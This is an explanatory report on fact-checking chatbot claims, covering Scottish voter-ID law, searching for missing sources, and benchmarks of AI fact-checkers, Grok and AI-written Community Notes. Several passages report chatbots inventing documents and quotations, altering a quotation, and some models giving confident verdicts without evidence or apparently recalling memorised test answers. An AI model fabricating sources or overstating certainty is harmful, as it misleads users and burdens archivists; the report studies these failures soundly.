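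According to a Scottish Parliament (2026) briefing, returning officers run the polling stations and count the votes in Scottish elections, while the Electoral Commission, the UK's elections watchdog, gives guidance. An Electoral Management Board coordinates the work. None of them decides whether voters need ID. Scottish ministers made the 2015 order with the Scottish Parliament's approval, so the order is the primary source for this claim.

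Rule 44 in Schedule 2 of *The Scottish Parliament (Elections etc.) Order 2015* lists the questions that polling staff may ask. They may ask people voting in their own name whether they are the person on the register and whether they have already voted. They may ask further questions of proxies, who vote on someone else's behalf, and of people who had arranged to vote by post. The rule forbids any other inquiry into a person's right to vote. Rule 46 requires staff to give a ballot paper to a voter who applies for one. On a plain reading, the order gave staff no power to demand photo ID.

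For UK parliamentary elections, Schedule 1 of the *Elections Act 2022* defines the ID requirements as paragraphs 1A to 1T of rule 37, on voting procedure, "as it extends to England and Wales and to Scotland". The Scottish order's rule on voting procedure, rule 46, has no such paragraphs. Rule 37 of that order is about sending out poll cards, so a reader who looked up rule 37 there by mistake would find nothing about ID.

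The context contains two exceptions. Rule 46 requires people registered anonymously to show their poll card, and rule 41 requires police officers and election staff who vote away from their own polling station to hand in a certificate. Neither document is photo ID, so the claim is still false, but it would also be false to say that nobody has to show anything.

The text of the order on the official legislation website is marked as up to date to 12 August 2026, three months after the election, so it could include changes made after the election. The notes under rules 44 and 46 exclude this for those two rules, because they give a start date of 16 December 2015 and list no amendments, whereas the notes under other rules do. The website also carries a warning that its revised texts may lag behind the law, which matters here because the Scottish Government's notes on the *Scottish Elections (Representation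 and Reform) Act 2025* describe a wide range of recent reforms.

Guidance written for this election fills that gap. The Electoral Commission's *Your guide to voting in the Scottish Parliament election* (2026) tells voters that they "do not need to show photo ID". The Commission's news release *More than 4 million voters ready to have their say* (2026), from the last days of the campaign, says the same. The guidance is a secondary source for the law, but its writers specialise in election rules and would almost certainly have known about a change this large.

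A reader could easily have landed on an out-of-date version of the order. The legislation website still carries *The Scottish Parliament (Elections etc.) Order 2015* as it stood in December 2015, labelled as replaced by a newer version in December 2020. The same page carries the note "no known outstanding effects", which could wrongly reassure someone who missed the label. Rule 44 is the same in both versions, so the old page happens to give the right answer, whereas the old text on Arizona's signature deadline gave the wrong one.

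### Why the error is plausible

Voters in Scotland need photo ID for some polls. West Lothian Council lists these as UK general elections since October 2023, UK by-elections, and recall petitions, which can remove a member of the UK Parliament. Anyone who voted in person in Scotland at the 2024 general election would have had to show ID, and could reasonably have expected to show it again in 2026.

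The rules differ because the two governments disagreed. The UK Parliament normally legislates on devolved matters only with the Scottish Parliament's consent. SPICe Spotlight (2021), the blog of the Scottish Parliament's research service, reported that the Scottish Government opposed the voter ID plans and recommended withholding consent. The House of Commons Library records that the Scottish and Welsh parliaments refused consent to some of the bill's measures on their own elections.

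Many official pages are easy to misread on this point. The day before the vote, the Electoral Commission issued a release headlined *Remember to bring your photo ID to vote in tomorrow’s election*. Its first sentence is addressed to voters in England, and the exception for Scotland and Wales comes near the end. West Lothian's page opens with the need for ID at UK elections and gives the Scottish exception several lines later. Cornwall Council writes in *Elections Act 2022 changes* that voter ID is required for "all elections and referendums", which is misleading outside England. A search that returned only the top of these pages could lead a model to answer "yes". This is a likely explanation for the chatbots' errors, but nobody has traced them to particular pages.

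People were at risk of the same mistake. In November 2024, Scottish minister Jamie Hepburn feared that misunderstanding about ID could keep voters in Scotland away from the polls, according to Caithness Business' *Call To Scrap UK Voter ID Requirements* (2024).

A checker's final note on the claim might read as follows.

> The claim that voters need photo ID is false for the Scottish Parliament election of 7 May 2026. The 2015 order gives polling staff no power to ask for it, and the Electoral Commission told voters they did not need it. The claim is true for UK parliamentary elections in Scotland. It has not been established which chatbots made the error, how often they made it, or whether any polling station wrongly asked for ID.

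The note should also give the date of the check. A bill before the UK Parliament would let voters use bank cards as ID, according to the House of Commons Library's *Showing ID when voting*. The bill would change which documents are accepted but not which elections require ID, so a checker could keep the same verdict.

### When a document or quotation cannot be found

Chatbots also attribute nonexistent documents to institutions. In *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, Vergano names two invented sources that people have looked for, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository. Showing that a source does not exist is harder than finding one that does, because a failed search may only mean that the checker looked in the wrong place.

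Suppose a chatbot cites a 1950s report from the ICRC's archives, with a title and a catalogue number. The checker first searches the ICRC's online catalogue for the number, then for words from the title, then for the supposed author and year. The searches are separate because one detail may be wrong and the rest right. Topaz and colleagues found real medical papers cited with another paper's identifier, and an archive reference can go wrong in the same way. If the number belongs to a different file, the reference is wrong as written, but a report with that title may still exist.

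The checker can next look outside the catalogue. The ICRC recommends published scholarly works that cite its archives, since a historian may have used the report and given a fuller reference. If the document was supposedly published online, a web archive may hold old copies of the institution's publications page. Finally, the checker can ask the archivists, who may know of files that the catalogue describes badly or not at all. The ICRC gives two innocent reasons why a cited document might not be found. The citation may be incomplete, or another institution may hold the document.

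How much a failed search proves depends on how likely it was to succeed if the document existed. Let p be the checker's estimate, before searching, of the probability that the document exists, and s the probability that the search would find it if it did. After a failed search, the probability that it exists is

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

Suppose a cited source has a 50 percent chance of existing before anyone searches for it. A journal leaves traces in library catalogues, indexes and other people's references, so a search might have a 95 percent chance of finding it if it exists. A failed search then cuts the probability that the journal exists to about 5 percent. A single archive file may appear in one catalogue under a vague title, so a search might have only a 60 percent chance of finding it, and the probability after a failed search is still about 29 percent. If the archivists then look too,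 with an 80 percent chance of finding a file that the catalogue search missed, the combined chance of finding it rises to 92 percent. If they also find nothing, the probability that the file exists falls to about 7 percent. These inputs are invented, but they show why it is worth asking the archivists. Repeating the first search on another site that uses the same catalogue would barely change the probability.

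Librarians have noticed the same difference. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told Vergano that for her staff "it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist". The library estimates that 15 percent of its emailed reference questions are generated by ChatGPT, and some of those cite invented documents.

The wording of the result should match the search.

| What the checker did | What the result supports |
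|---|---|
| Searched the web for the exact title | No page with this title turned up |
| Searched the issuer's catalogue by number, title, author and year | The catalogue does not list it |
| Also searched scholarly works and asked the archivists | The institution knows of no such document, and it probably does not exist |
| Found that the number belongs to another file | The reference is wrong, whether or not the document exists |

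Quotations need a different search. If the chatbot names an occasion, a full recording or transcript can settle whether the person said the words there. Otherwise, they could have come from any interview or speech, including many that nobody recorded. Searching only for the exact words can also miss a real statement. A search for "drastic pay reductions", Perplexity's altered quotation, would fail even though the union leader had made the point in other words. A careful checker searches for the idea as well as the wording, including in the original language, then asks the speaker's office. A denial from that office is good evidence against a harmless quotation but weaker evidence against an embarrassing one.

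The finding about Scottish voter ID was also a negative result, but far stronger than any archive search could provide. Rule 44 lists every permitted question and forbids all others, so the checker only had to read the list. Complete lists of candidates or members allow the same kind of proof.

### The limits of official records

Official sources can be wrong. The Electoral Commission's guide for Scottish voters says they do not need their poll card, but under rule 46 anonymous voters do. These voters may get separate instructions, but one who relied on the guide could leave the card at home. Only someone who compared the guide with the law would notice the error, which is a reason to check the rule itself rather than rely on an institution's summary.

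Official sources can also be self-serving. A police force's report on a death in custody is a primary source for the force's account, but the force has an interest in how that account reads. Establishing what happened would take evidence from outside the force, such as medical findings or a bystander's video. A milder case is the ICRC's assurance that a missing reference does not mean it is withholding information. The assurance is very likely true, but an archive that was hiding a file would give the same one. Historians' citations are useful partly because the ICRC does not control them.

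A record may change or disappear after someone cites it, as happened with the US government pages behind many of the broken links in the Brennan Center's test. A web archive often has a copy, and a checker can save a dated copy at the time of the check. Neither fully solves the problem, because web archives miss pages and the ICRC's archives also face many challenges in preserving digital records. A removed page is still evidence of what the institution once published, and its removal alone does not show that the content was false.

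Readers without legal training can misread a genuine record. Parts of Schedule 1 of the *Elections Act 2022*, for example, took effect in August 2022 "for specified purposes" and others in January 2023, and one published version carries a warning that it contains provisions not valid on the date it shows. This is a serious problem with telling everyone to read the law, and the best solution is to read a specialist's summary alongside it. The House of Commons Library and Full Fact's *What photo ID do you need to vote in the UK?* both confirm that Scottish Parliament elections do not require photo ID. If they had disagreed with the checker's reading of rule 44, the checker would more likely have been wrong, and the next step would have been to ask the Electoral Commission.

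The strongest objection to tracing claims to their primary sources is that nobody has time to do it for every claim. Journalists in the EBU study reported that checking one answer could take several hours, and Falls expects her library to limit the time it spends on verification. Checkers therefore have to rank claims by how doubtful they are and how much harm a mistake would do. In the ISD and IFPG tests, about one in eight chatbot answers to practical voting questions was outdated or wrong. If acting on a wrong answer would waste two hours, the expected loss from not checking is 120 ÷ 8 = 15 minutes, so a five-minute check that catches nearly every error is worthwhile. The same check is not worthwhile if a mistake would waste only ten minutes, because the expected loss is then little more than a minute.

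How much harm a mistake does also depends on the reader. A Scottish voter who always carries a driving licence is not harmed by believing the false claim about ID, but one with no photo ID might stay at home. Fact-checking organisations have to consider all their readers, and under the International Fact-Checking Network's code they should choose claims mainly by reach and importance. Claims about voter ID rank high on both. Local Government Lawyer reports that 20 percent of UK adults in Demos's polling said they had used an AI chatbot or AI search service for information about the May 2026 elections.

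When a chatbot invents a source, much of the resulting work currently falls on people who never used the chatbot, such as archivists who search for a file that doesn't exist. The Library of Virginia plans to ask researchers to vet their sources before sending a request and to disclose when a source came from AI. Researchers, who can still see the chatbot's answer, would then do the first few minutes of checking.

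## How well models work as fact-checkers

Tracing one claim to its source can take a person hours, so researchers have tried for more than a decade to automate the work. The detectors described earlier compare a text with a given document, but an automated fact-checker has to find the documents itself. It then gives the claim a verdict, such as supported, refuted or not enough evidence.

### One claim, six stages

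Suppose someone posts, "Kentucky deserves better. Rand Paul supported the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which passed the Senate by one vote." *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) uses the claim about Paul, a Republican senator, to demonstrate its fact-checking program. Most such programs go through some version of the following stages.

| Stage | What the program should do with this post | What can go wrong |
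|---|---|---|
| Choose a checkable claim | Drop "Kentucky deserves better", which is an opinion | It tries to check the opinion |
| Split the claim | Separate "Paul supported the act" from "it passed the Senate by one vote" | It checks only one part |
| Search | Look for the Senate's vote on the act | The results predate the final vote |
| Select evidence | Keep the roll call of July 1, 2025 | It keeps an article about Paul's support for tax cuts instead |
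| Reach a verdict | Refute the first part, since Paul voted no, and support the second, since the vote was 51 to 50 | It gives the whole post one verdict |
| Justify the verdict | Link to the roll call and explain that Paul favoured the tax cuts but opposed raising the debt limit | The link does not support the explanation |

An early mistake usually carries through to the final answer. If the search finds only articles in which Paul praises the tax cuts, a model can reason well and still wrongly answer "supported".

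ClaimCheck uses a small open model, Qwen3-4B, for everything except the search. The model writes the queries, summarises each page and discards the unhelpful ones. It then combines the summaries and decides whether to search again before giving a verdict. ClaimCheck has no separate stage for splitting claims, though the model often splits them in its written reasoning. Checking a claim takes about a minute.

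### Test claims and how to score verdicts

Two collections of test claims shaped this design. For FEVER (2018), annotators wrote claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia, then labelled each claim and marked the sentences that justified the label. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) credit FEVER with establishing the usual division between finding evidence and judging the claim. Its three verdicts are still standard. AVeriTeC (2023) instead uses 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, with evidence from the open web written as questions and answers. It adds a fourth verdict for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence.

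Fact-checkers write mostly about false claims, so AVeriTeC's verdicts are skewed toward "refuted". Putta and colleagues tested ClaimCheck on the 500 claims in AVeriTeC's development set, of which 61 percent are refuted, 24 percent supported, 8 percent conflicting and 7 percent short of evidence. A program that always answered "refuted" would be 61 percent accurate on these claims. GPT-4o, answering from memory, was only 53 percent accurate.

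Many studies also report macro F1, which gives every verdict equal weight. For one verdict, precision is the share of the program's uses of it that are right, and recall is the share of the claims deserving it that receive it. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores across the verdicts. Suppose 60 of 100 claims are refuted, 30 are supported and 10 lack enough evidence to decide, and a program answers "refuted" every time. Its accuracy is 60 percent. For "refuted", precision is 0.6 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.75. F1 is 0 for the other two verdicts, so macro F1 is 0.25.

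### Checking a claim or reading the answer

The US fact-checking organisation PolitiFact rates claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested how well 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek reproduced these ratings. The main comparison covers 6,137 claims that PolitiFact checked between 2007 and 2024. Each model received the claim and the name of who had made it, and could answer that it lacked enough information.

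Standard models working from memory had macro F1 scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. The changes from there depended on what the team added.

| Addition | Change in macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Reasoning before answering | Gains averaged 0.06, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost 0.03 |
| Web search, GPT-4o | +0.50 |
| Web search, GPT-4o mini | +0.35 |
| Web search, Gemini models | Lower than without search |
| Summaries of PolitiFact articles, standard models | +0.26 to +0.66 |

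In tests by DeVerna and colleagues, search greatly improved GPT-4o's fact-checking, but the Gemini models almost never cited a page, which suggests that their search was barely working. The researchers call the overall gains from search moderate, but that averages these very different results.

With the summaries, macro F1 rose by 233 percent on average across the models. The percentage is large partly because the starting scores were low. A rise from 0.25 to 0.83, for example, is an increase of about 233 percent. GPT-4o with nine summaries per claim scored highest, at 0.90.

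GPT-3.5 had condensed each PolitiFact article into one of those summaries, a paragraph long, and the team added PolitiFact's verdict in brackets at the end. When a model received six summaries, the one about the claim it was checking was among them 98 percent of the time. The model mostly had to recognise the right summary and copy its verdict. This tests reading, and it cannot establish the team's conclusion that models reason well enough and lack only the right information. The team could have tested that better by removing the verdicts and the articles' conclusions and leaving only the evidence.

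Web search gave models some of the same help. GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46 percent of its answers. Finding that article is useful to someone who wants to know whether a politician's claim is true, and it happens often because politicians repeat themselves, but it doesn't help with claims that nobody has checked yet.

The scoring also understates how well the models did from memory, because it counted "False" as wrong when PolitiFact had chosen "Pants on Fire", though both ratings mean the claim is untrue. DeVerna and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3 was right almost 70 percent of the time when the six ratings were reduced to true and false.

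Usmanova and colleagues came closer to testing reasoning. They gave two Llama models the evidence that human annotators had marked as relevant, without the verdict, instead of passages from a simple search. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points across four sets of claims. Better evidence therefore helps a lot even when it doesn't include the answer, though much less than the 233 percent figure suggests.

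### Leakage

Test results are hard to interpret when a system finds the published fact-check from which the test took its claim, a problem called leakage. ClaimCheck prevents most leakage by excluding pages published after the date recorded for the claim, and it still reached 76.4 percent accuracy on AVeriTeC. GPT-4o with OpenAI's search tool scored 74.6 percent, but Putta and colleagues could not limit that tool by date, and it often retrieved the fact-checks themselves.

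ClaimCheck's result is impressive for a model that runs on a home graphics card, but it is less clear that the program is better than its rivals. An older system built on the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 75.2 percent, and the margin of error on 500 claims is nearly 4 points.

Written reasoning mattered much more here than in the PolitiFact study. On 100 of the claims, ClaimCheck was right 75 percent of the time with reasoning on at every stage and 54 percent with it off. This is probably because ClaimCheck's model had pages to compare and weigh, while the reasoning models in the PolitiFact study had only their memory.

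Limiting searches by date doesn't remove fact-checks that were in a model's training data. Usmanova and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8, the newest model in any of these tests, 63 AVeriTeC claims without evidence, and it got 81 percent right. GPT-4o's 53 percent came from a different selection of claims, but the gap is too wide for that difference to explain. Opus may have learned more about the world in training, or it may have memorized the fact-checks, which had been online for years. AVeriTeC scores can't separate these explanations, so the benchmark is becoming a poor test of new models.

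Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) designed *LiveFact* to avoid this problem by using fresh news. The first edition has 4,392 claims about 737 events from November 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the claims and people reviewed them. Each model judged every claim three times, using the evidence available three days before the event, on the day and three days after. The correct verdict could change as evidence arrived. Three days before the event, the available evidence could not settle 84 percent of claims, so their correct verdict was "ambiguous". That share fell to 34 percent three days after the event.

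| Model | Accuracy, three days before | Macro F1, three days before | Accuracy, three days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 0.64 | 77% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67% | 0.54 | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 0.60 | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% | 0.34 | 69% |

Llama 3.3 70B repeatedly answered "real" or "fake" when it had no basis for either. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was more cautious, but it was right only half the time once it had the evidence, so its caution did not reflect good judgment. In the early round, a program that always answered "ambiguous" would be 84 percent accurate, and none of the 18 models beat that. The program's macro F1 would be only about 0.30, so the F1 column is more informative than accuracy.

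LiveFact also checks for memorised answers by replacing names in both the claim and the evidence, for example turning "Trump" into "Wannetta". A model that relies on the evidence should give the same verdict, so one that changes its verdict may have been relying on memorised information about Trump. A weakness affecting all of LiveFact's scores is that the models judged claims from headlines, because Xu and colleagues kept only the titles, sources and dates of web pages to respect copyright.

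### Scores that do not carry over

A system that does well on one set of claims may do badly on another. Usmanova and colleagues ran the same systems on AVeriTeC and three sets of scientific and climate claims. Sanctuary, the runner-up in AVeriTeC's 2025 contest, scored a macro F1 of 0.70 on biomedical claims written by experts but 0.31 on climate claims from social media.

On those climate claims, a simple statistical model that looked only at the words in each claim was 60 percent accurate. Sanctuary and the contest's winner, AIC CTU, searched for evidence and were 37 and 40 percent accurate, respectively. The comparison is a little unfair, because the simple model had trained on similar claims and the contest systems had not. But it shows that many of the verdicts can be predicted from the wording of the claims, so a high score doesn't prove that a system weighed any evidence.

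Poor evidence can make a model less accurate. On the 63 AVeriTeC claims, Opus 4.8 scored 81 percent with no evidence supplied, 38 percent with passages found by a word-matching search, and 87 percent with the annotators' evidence. Usmanova and colleagues conclude that search is the main limit on accuracy even for a very capable model. Part of the drop may instead come from the scoring, which would have marked "not enough evidence" wrong even if the passages were irrelevant and that was the right answer to give about them. The search was also far cruder than those in commercial chatbots, so the 38 percent figure is a poor guide to how Claude would do with its own web search. Comparable results for newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, do not seem to exist yet.

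Several systems also answered "refuted" too often. Llama 3.1 70B was the most extreme, giving that verdict to more than 85 percent of one set of climate claims when it was correct for fewer than 20 percent. This tendency lowers accuracy only a little on AVeriTeC, where most of the claims are false, but it would lower accuracy more in ordinary use. Suppose a program recognises 90 percent of false claims and 60 percent of true ones. It is right 81 percent of the time if 70 percent of the claims are false, but only 75 percent of the time if half are. In both cases it wrongly rejects 40 percent of the true claims.

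Some verdicts are marked wrong because of faults in the answer key. Usmanova and colleagues had two Claude models review 40 verdicts marked wrong, and both judged 38 percent of them to be labelling mistakes or debatable cases. This is a rough estimate, since the sample was small and the reviewers were language models that agreed on only 72 percent of cases. The 38 percent is a share of the errors, not of all labels, so if a system gets 30 percent of claims wrong, about 11 percent of its results are in dispute. The team advises ignoring differences of less than about 5 points, which would include ClaimCheck's lead over its closest rivals.

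### Why "not enough evidence" is so hard

On claims from the open web, systems do worse on "not enough evidence" than on the other two standard verdicts. The table shows F1 scores on AVeriTeC for Sanctuary and for Llama 3.1 70B with a simple search.

| Verdict | Share of AVeriTeC claims | Sanctuary | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 61% | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Supported | 24% | 0.73 | 0.71 |
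| Not enough evidence | 7% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Conflicting evidence | 8% | 0.18 | 0.00 |

Systems struggle with the verdict "not enough evidence" partly because it is rare, so they have few examples to learn from. A deeper reason is that the verdict depends on the evidence available to the checker as well as on the facts. Unlike the question of whether Rand Paul voted for the act, the question of whether there is enough evidence that he privately urged a colleague to vote for it can have a different answer for each checker, depending on which pages exist and how many of them the checker has found. If a program searches better than the original fact-checker did and settles the claim, the answer key will count its verdict as wrong.

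The boundary with "refuted" is also unclear. As with a missing document, finding nothing counts against a claim only if the search would probably have found evidence for it had the claim been true. A program that finds no support has to judge how likely the search was to find it, and people disagree about this too. On one set of climate claims, about 30 percent of the errors that Usmanova and colleagues sampled involved this verdict.

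"Not enough information" is an easier verdict when the evidence has clear limits. On the biomedical claims, where the only question was whether a fixed collection of 5,183 abstracts supported or refuted each claim, Sanctuary's F1 for that verdict was 0.67, almost the same as for "refuted".

### Treating a wrong verdict as worse than none

An accuracy score penalizes a needless "not enough evidence" verdict as much as a false accusation of error. Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues (2026) built *CLAIMGATE* on the principle that these mistakes are not equally bad. The program checks spoken claims about the law, such as those made during a traffic stop in Florida or Texas, against the official statutes. It labels each claim supported, contradicted or not covered. The team counts contradicting a true claim or supporting a false one as a serious error.

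In CLAIMGATE, a language model restates the claim as a plain rule, picks one of five retrieved laws, quotes the relevant words and judges whether the rule and the quote mean the same thing. Ordinary code then turns that judgment into a verdict, which is "not covered" if the model cited no law. This method helps with negatively worded claims. When asked for a verdict outright, the same model made 13 serious errors instead of 5, mostly by contradicting true claims that contained words like "can't" or "only".

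On 141 test claims, the program was 80 percent accurate. In 23 of its 28 mistakes, it answered "not covered" although the law settled the claim. Without retrieved laws, the same model made 20 serious errors.

A model twice the size was slightly more accurate, at 83 percent, but made 13 serious errors. For instance, it rejected a correct statement of Florida's blood-alcohol limit because the statute called 0.08 an "unlawful" level. Which model is better depends on how heavily serious errors are penalized. Under the kind of scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, with a penalty of L for each serious error, the smaller model scores 113 − 5L and the larger one 117 − 13L, so the smaller one is better whenever L is above 0.5. If L is 3, the smaller model scores 98 and the larger one 78.

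These numbers are small, and the difference in serious errors between the two models could be due to chance. Forcha and colleagues also wrote the test claims and developed the instructions with the smaller model. The evidence that retrieval helps is stronger, because the same program also made fewer serious errors on claims about allergies with retrieved guidance (5) than without it (20).

### Grok's answers on X

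Many people now use a model to fact-check posts on X by replying "@grok is this true?". According to the publication Indicator, this was the most common message to Grok in the six months after X added the chatbot. These requests include many true claims, unlike a test set.

*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) covers a tenth of such requests from January and February 2026. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51 percent of them true. Professional fact-checkers seldom publish ratings of "true". Only 11 percent of PolitiFact's ratings are "True" or "Mostly True", according to figures cited in the paper. A system that had learned from fact-checkers' output to expect falsehoods would be badly prepared for the claims people on X ask about.

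The 51 percent figure is based on Grok's verdicts, so Wack and Warren used Perplexity's search model to check a sample of the same posts. When it reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 percent of its "false" ones. Two chatbots can make the same mistakes, so their agreement shows only that Grok was not answering at random.

Grok declined to give a verdict on only 2 percent of the posts and gave a mixed verdict on 20 percent. It named a source or gave a link in only 30 percent of its answers. Another 60 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 10 percent cited no evidence. Readers would have had to search for evidence themselves to check most of its answers.

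Grok also does badly soon after news breaks, when people may need it most. In *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), the Digital Forensic Research Lab, which studies online disinformation, examined about 130,000 posts from the first days of the Israel-Iran conflict in June 2025. It found that Grok was inconsistent and had trouble recognising AI-generated images and video. This fits Full Fact's later finding that Grok made the most errors before a fact-check was available.

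### How often professional fact-checkers agree

Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand compared Grok's ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. One version of *@Grok Is This True?*, which covers requests from 2025, reports that Grok agreed with the professionals on 54.5 percent of ratings for 100 posts, and Perplexity on 57.7 percent. The professionals agreed with one another 64.0 percent of the time. Wack and Warren quote different figures from the same project, based on 188 posts and three fact-checkers. In those figures, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time.

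Grok was clearly worse than a professional in the first set of figures but about as good in the second. The larger sample deserves more weight. The second figure may also describe Grok 3 as developers use it rather than the bot on X, since the first version had found that developer versions of Grok agreed with professionals about as often as professionals agreed with one another.

Grok's accuracy may be higher than its 58 percent agreement rate with fact-checkers, because fact-checkers also make mistakes. Suppose every post has one correct rating, each fact-checker finds it with probability a, and people who miss it never choose the same wrong rating. Two fact-checkers then agree with probability a². If that is 0.593, a is about 0.77. A flawless checker would agree with any one of them only 77 percent of the time, and Grok's 57.9 percent agreement would correspond to an accuracy of about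 0.579 / 0.77, or 75 percent. This is only a rough guide, because real fact-checkers share some mistakes and some posts have no single correct rating.

Many disagreements are also mild. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6 percent of posts, and one rated a post true and the other false in only 13.6 percent of cases. In the remaining third, they differed by degree or one of them was undecided.

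Low agreement among professionals affects the other tests too. PolitiFact's six ratings are one organisation's judgment, and a second team of fact-checkers would probably not reproduce them with a macro F1 of 0.90. GPT-4o did when it had the summaries, which is a further sign of copying. However, professionals may agree more often on the claims a fact-checking organisation chooses to publish on than on the posts in the Grok study, which were whatever users asked about and were probably vaguer.

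### AI-written Community Notes

Community Notes is X's system for correcting posts. Volunteers write short notes with sources, other volunteers rate them, and X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, outside developers and X have been able to run AI programs that write notes, but people still decide which ones appear.

AI quickly took over much of the writing of Community Notes on X. An early count in the *Columbia Journalism Review* found that eight AI accounts wrote between 5 and 10 percent of the notes the public saw each day. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run Community Notes, reports that X's own AI writer produced 52 percent of them by June 2026.

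X's note writer follows the stages of the fact-checking pipeline, but at each stage it predicts what people will rate as helpful, which is related to accuracy but isn't the same thing. It takes posts that users have flagged or asked Grok about and estimates which are likely to end up with a helpful note. Two versions of Grok then search for evidence and write drafts. Other models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike, and a final program deletes published notes whose early ratings are poor.

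Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared 1,614 notes by their own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same X posts. X showed 13 percent of the AI notes and 18 percent of the human notes. But the AI writer could start only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. Individual raters preferred the AI notes. Politically moderate raters scored them about 0.10 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the advantage was smallest among raters furthest to the right. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes still did slightly better.

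Neither study had professionals check whether the notes were true. Raters who normally disagree are a good safeguard against partisan notes, but they may all miss the same error in a fluent note with links to respectable sources. The best evidence on accuracy that Miller and colleagues cite is a 2024 study that found 97 percent of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes before AI note writers existed.

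Notes also reach few of the posts that people have doubts about. In Wack and Warren's final sample, 3.3 percent of posts carried a visible note. *Asking Grok* (2026), a separate analysis of Grok's replies, found that only 7,745 of 69,157 posts had any note, shown or not. The gap is widest for true posts, because X does not display notes that confirm a post is accurate. Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts that Wack and Warren studied. For a reader who doubts a true post, Grok's answer may be the only fact-check on the page.

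## How well people check claims, with and without AI

When people check claims themselves, their method can matter more than their education. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 first-year Stanford University students judge unfamiliar websites. The participants could search the whole web and described their thinking aloud as they worked.

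In one task, participants compared articles about bullying on the websites of two medical groups with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics, the world's largest professional organisation of paediatricians, has 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians broke away from it in 2002 over its support for adoption by gay couples, and has an estimated 200 to 500 members. Answers scored 2 points for an accurate, specific description of a group, 1 for a vague one and 0 for a wrong conclusion, such as that the two were equally trustworthy.

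Another task used an article on minimumwage.com, which argues that higher wages would lead to higher food prices and fewer jobs. The site belongs to the Employment Policies Institute, which calls itself a non-profit research organisation. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created both the site and the institute.

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
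|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for judging the College (out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Average score for judging the Academy (out of 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Average time before leaving the College's page, for those who left | 32 seconds | 88 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Found the firm behind minimumwage.com | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |
| Average time to find it | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

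Every fact-checker rated the Academy's site as more reliable than the College's. Five of the historians would not choose between the two, and 60 percent of the students chose the College's.

### Why leaving the site worked

The fact-checkers read laterally, meaning they left the unfamiliar site and used other sources to find out who was behind it. One of them spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for the College's name. He found a Wikipedia entry that described its split from the Academy and linked to a *Boston Globe* story and other reports. He returned to the article after 80 seconds and noticed its advice that schools should not single out any group of pupils. He now recognised this as an argument against programmes that protect gay pupils, and said he would never have known that from the article alone.

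Most of the historians and students judged the College by its own website, even if they clicked beyond the first page. Close reading is a good way to find contradictions in a text, but the College controlled everything on its site. The article had an abstract, a doctor's name and a list of references, and the site had an official-looking logo and a .org address. Seven of the ten historians commented on the references, and several said these made them trust the site. Most of the references were to real journals, but anyone can cite one, and a citation does not show that the journal supports the advice or that the College speaks for paediatricians.

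Lateral reading also takes some skill at searching. One historian tried to look up minimumwage.com but typed its name as ordinary words and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. She gave up and went back to reading the site.

The groups were small, and the fact-checkers do this work for a living. Wineburg and McGrew also chose sites whose appearance was misleading, so their results exaggerate how badly close reading works on ordinary pages. The fact-checkers all judged the Academy correctly too, so they were not simply suspicious of everything.

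### Whether people can learn it

*Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) compared sections of a first-year civics course at a large public university. In some sections, 136 students spent six classes and three homework assignments on lateral reading, while 94 students in the others took the usual course. Four instructors each taught both kinds of section. Before and after, the students judged four items, such as a photograph or a news story, and explained their reasoning. Students scored 4 if they looked elsewhere and reached the right conclusion, and 1 if they only reacted to the item itself.

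The average score of the students who had the lessons rose from 1.21 to 2.22, while the others stayed at about 1.2. For a student who attempted no homework, the lessons multiplied the odds of a higher score by 5.66 (95 percent confidence interval 2.3 to 13.7). The statistical model includes homework as a separate factor because the comparison group had none. Each assignment attempted multiplied the odds by a further 1.62, so the combined figure for a student who attempted two, the most common number, is about 15 (5.66 × 1.62²). Some of the increase linked to homework may reflect diligence, since students who do their homework might have improved more anyway.

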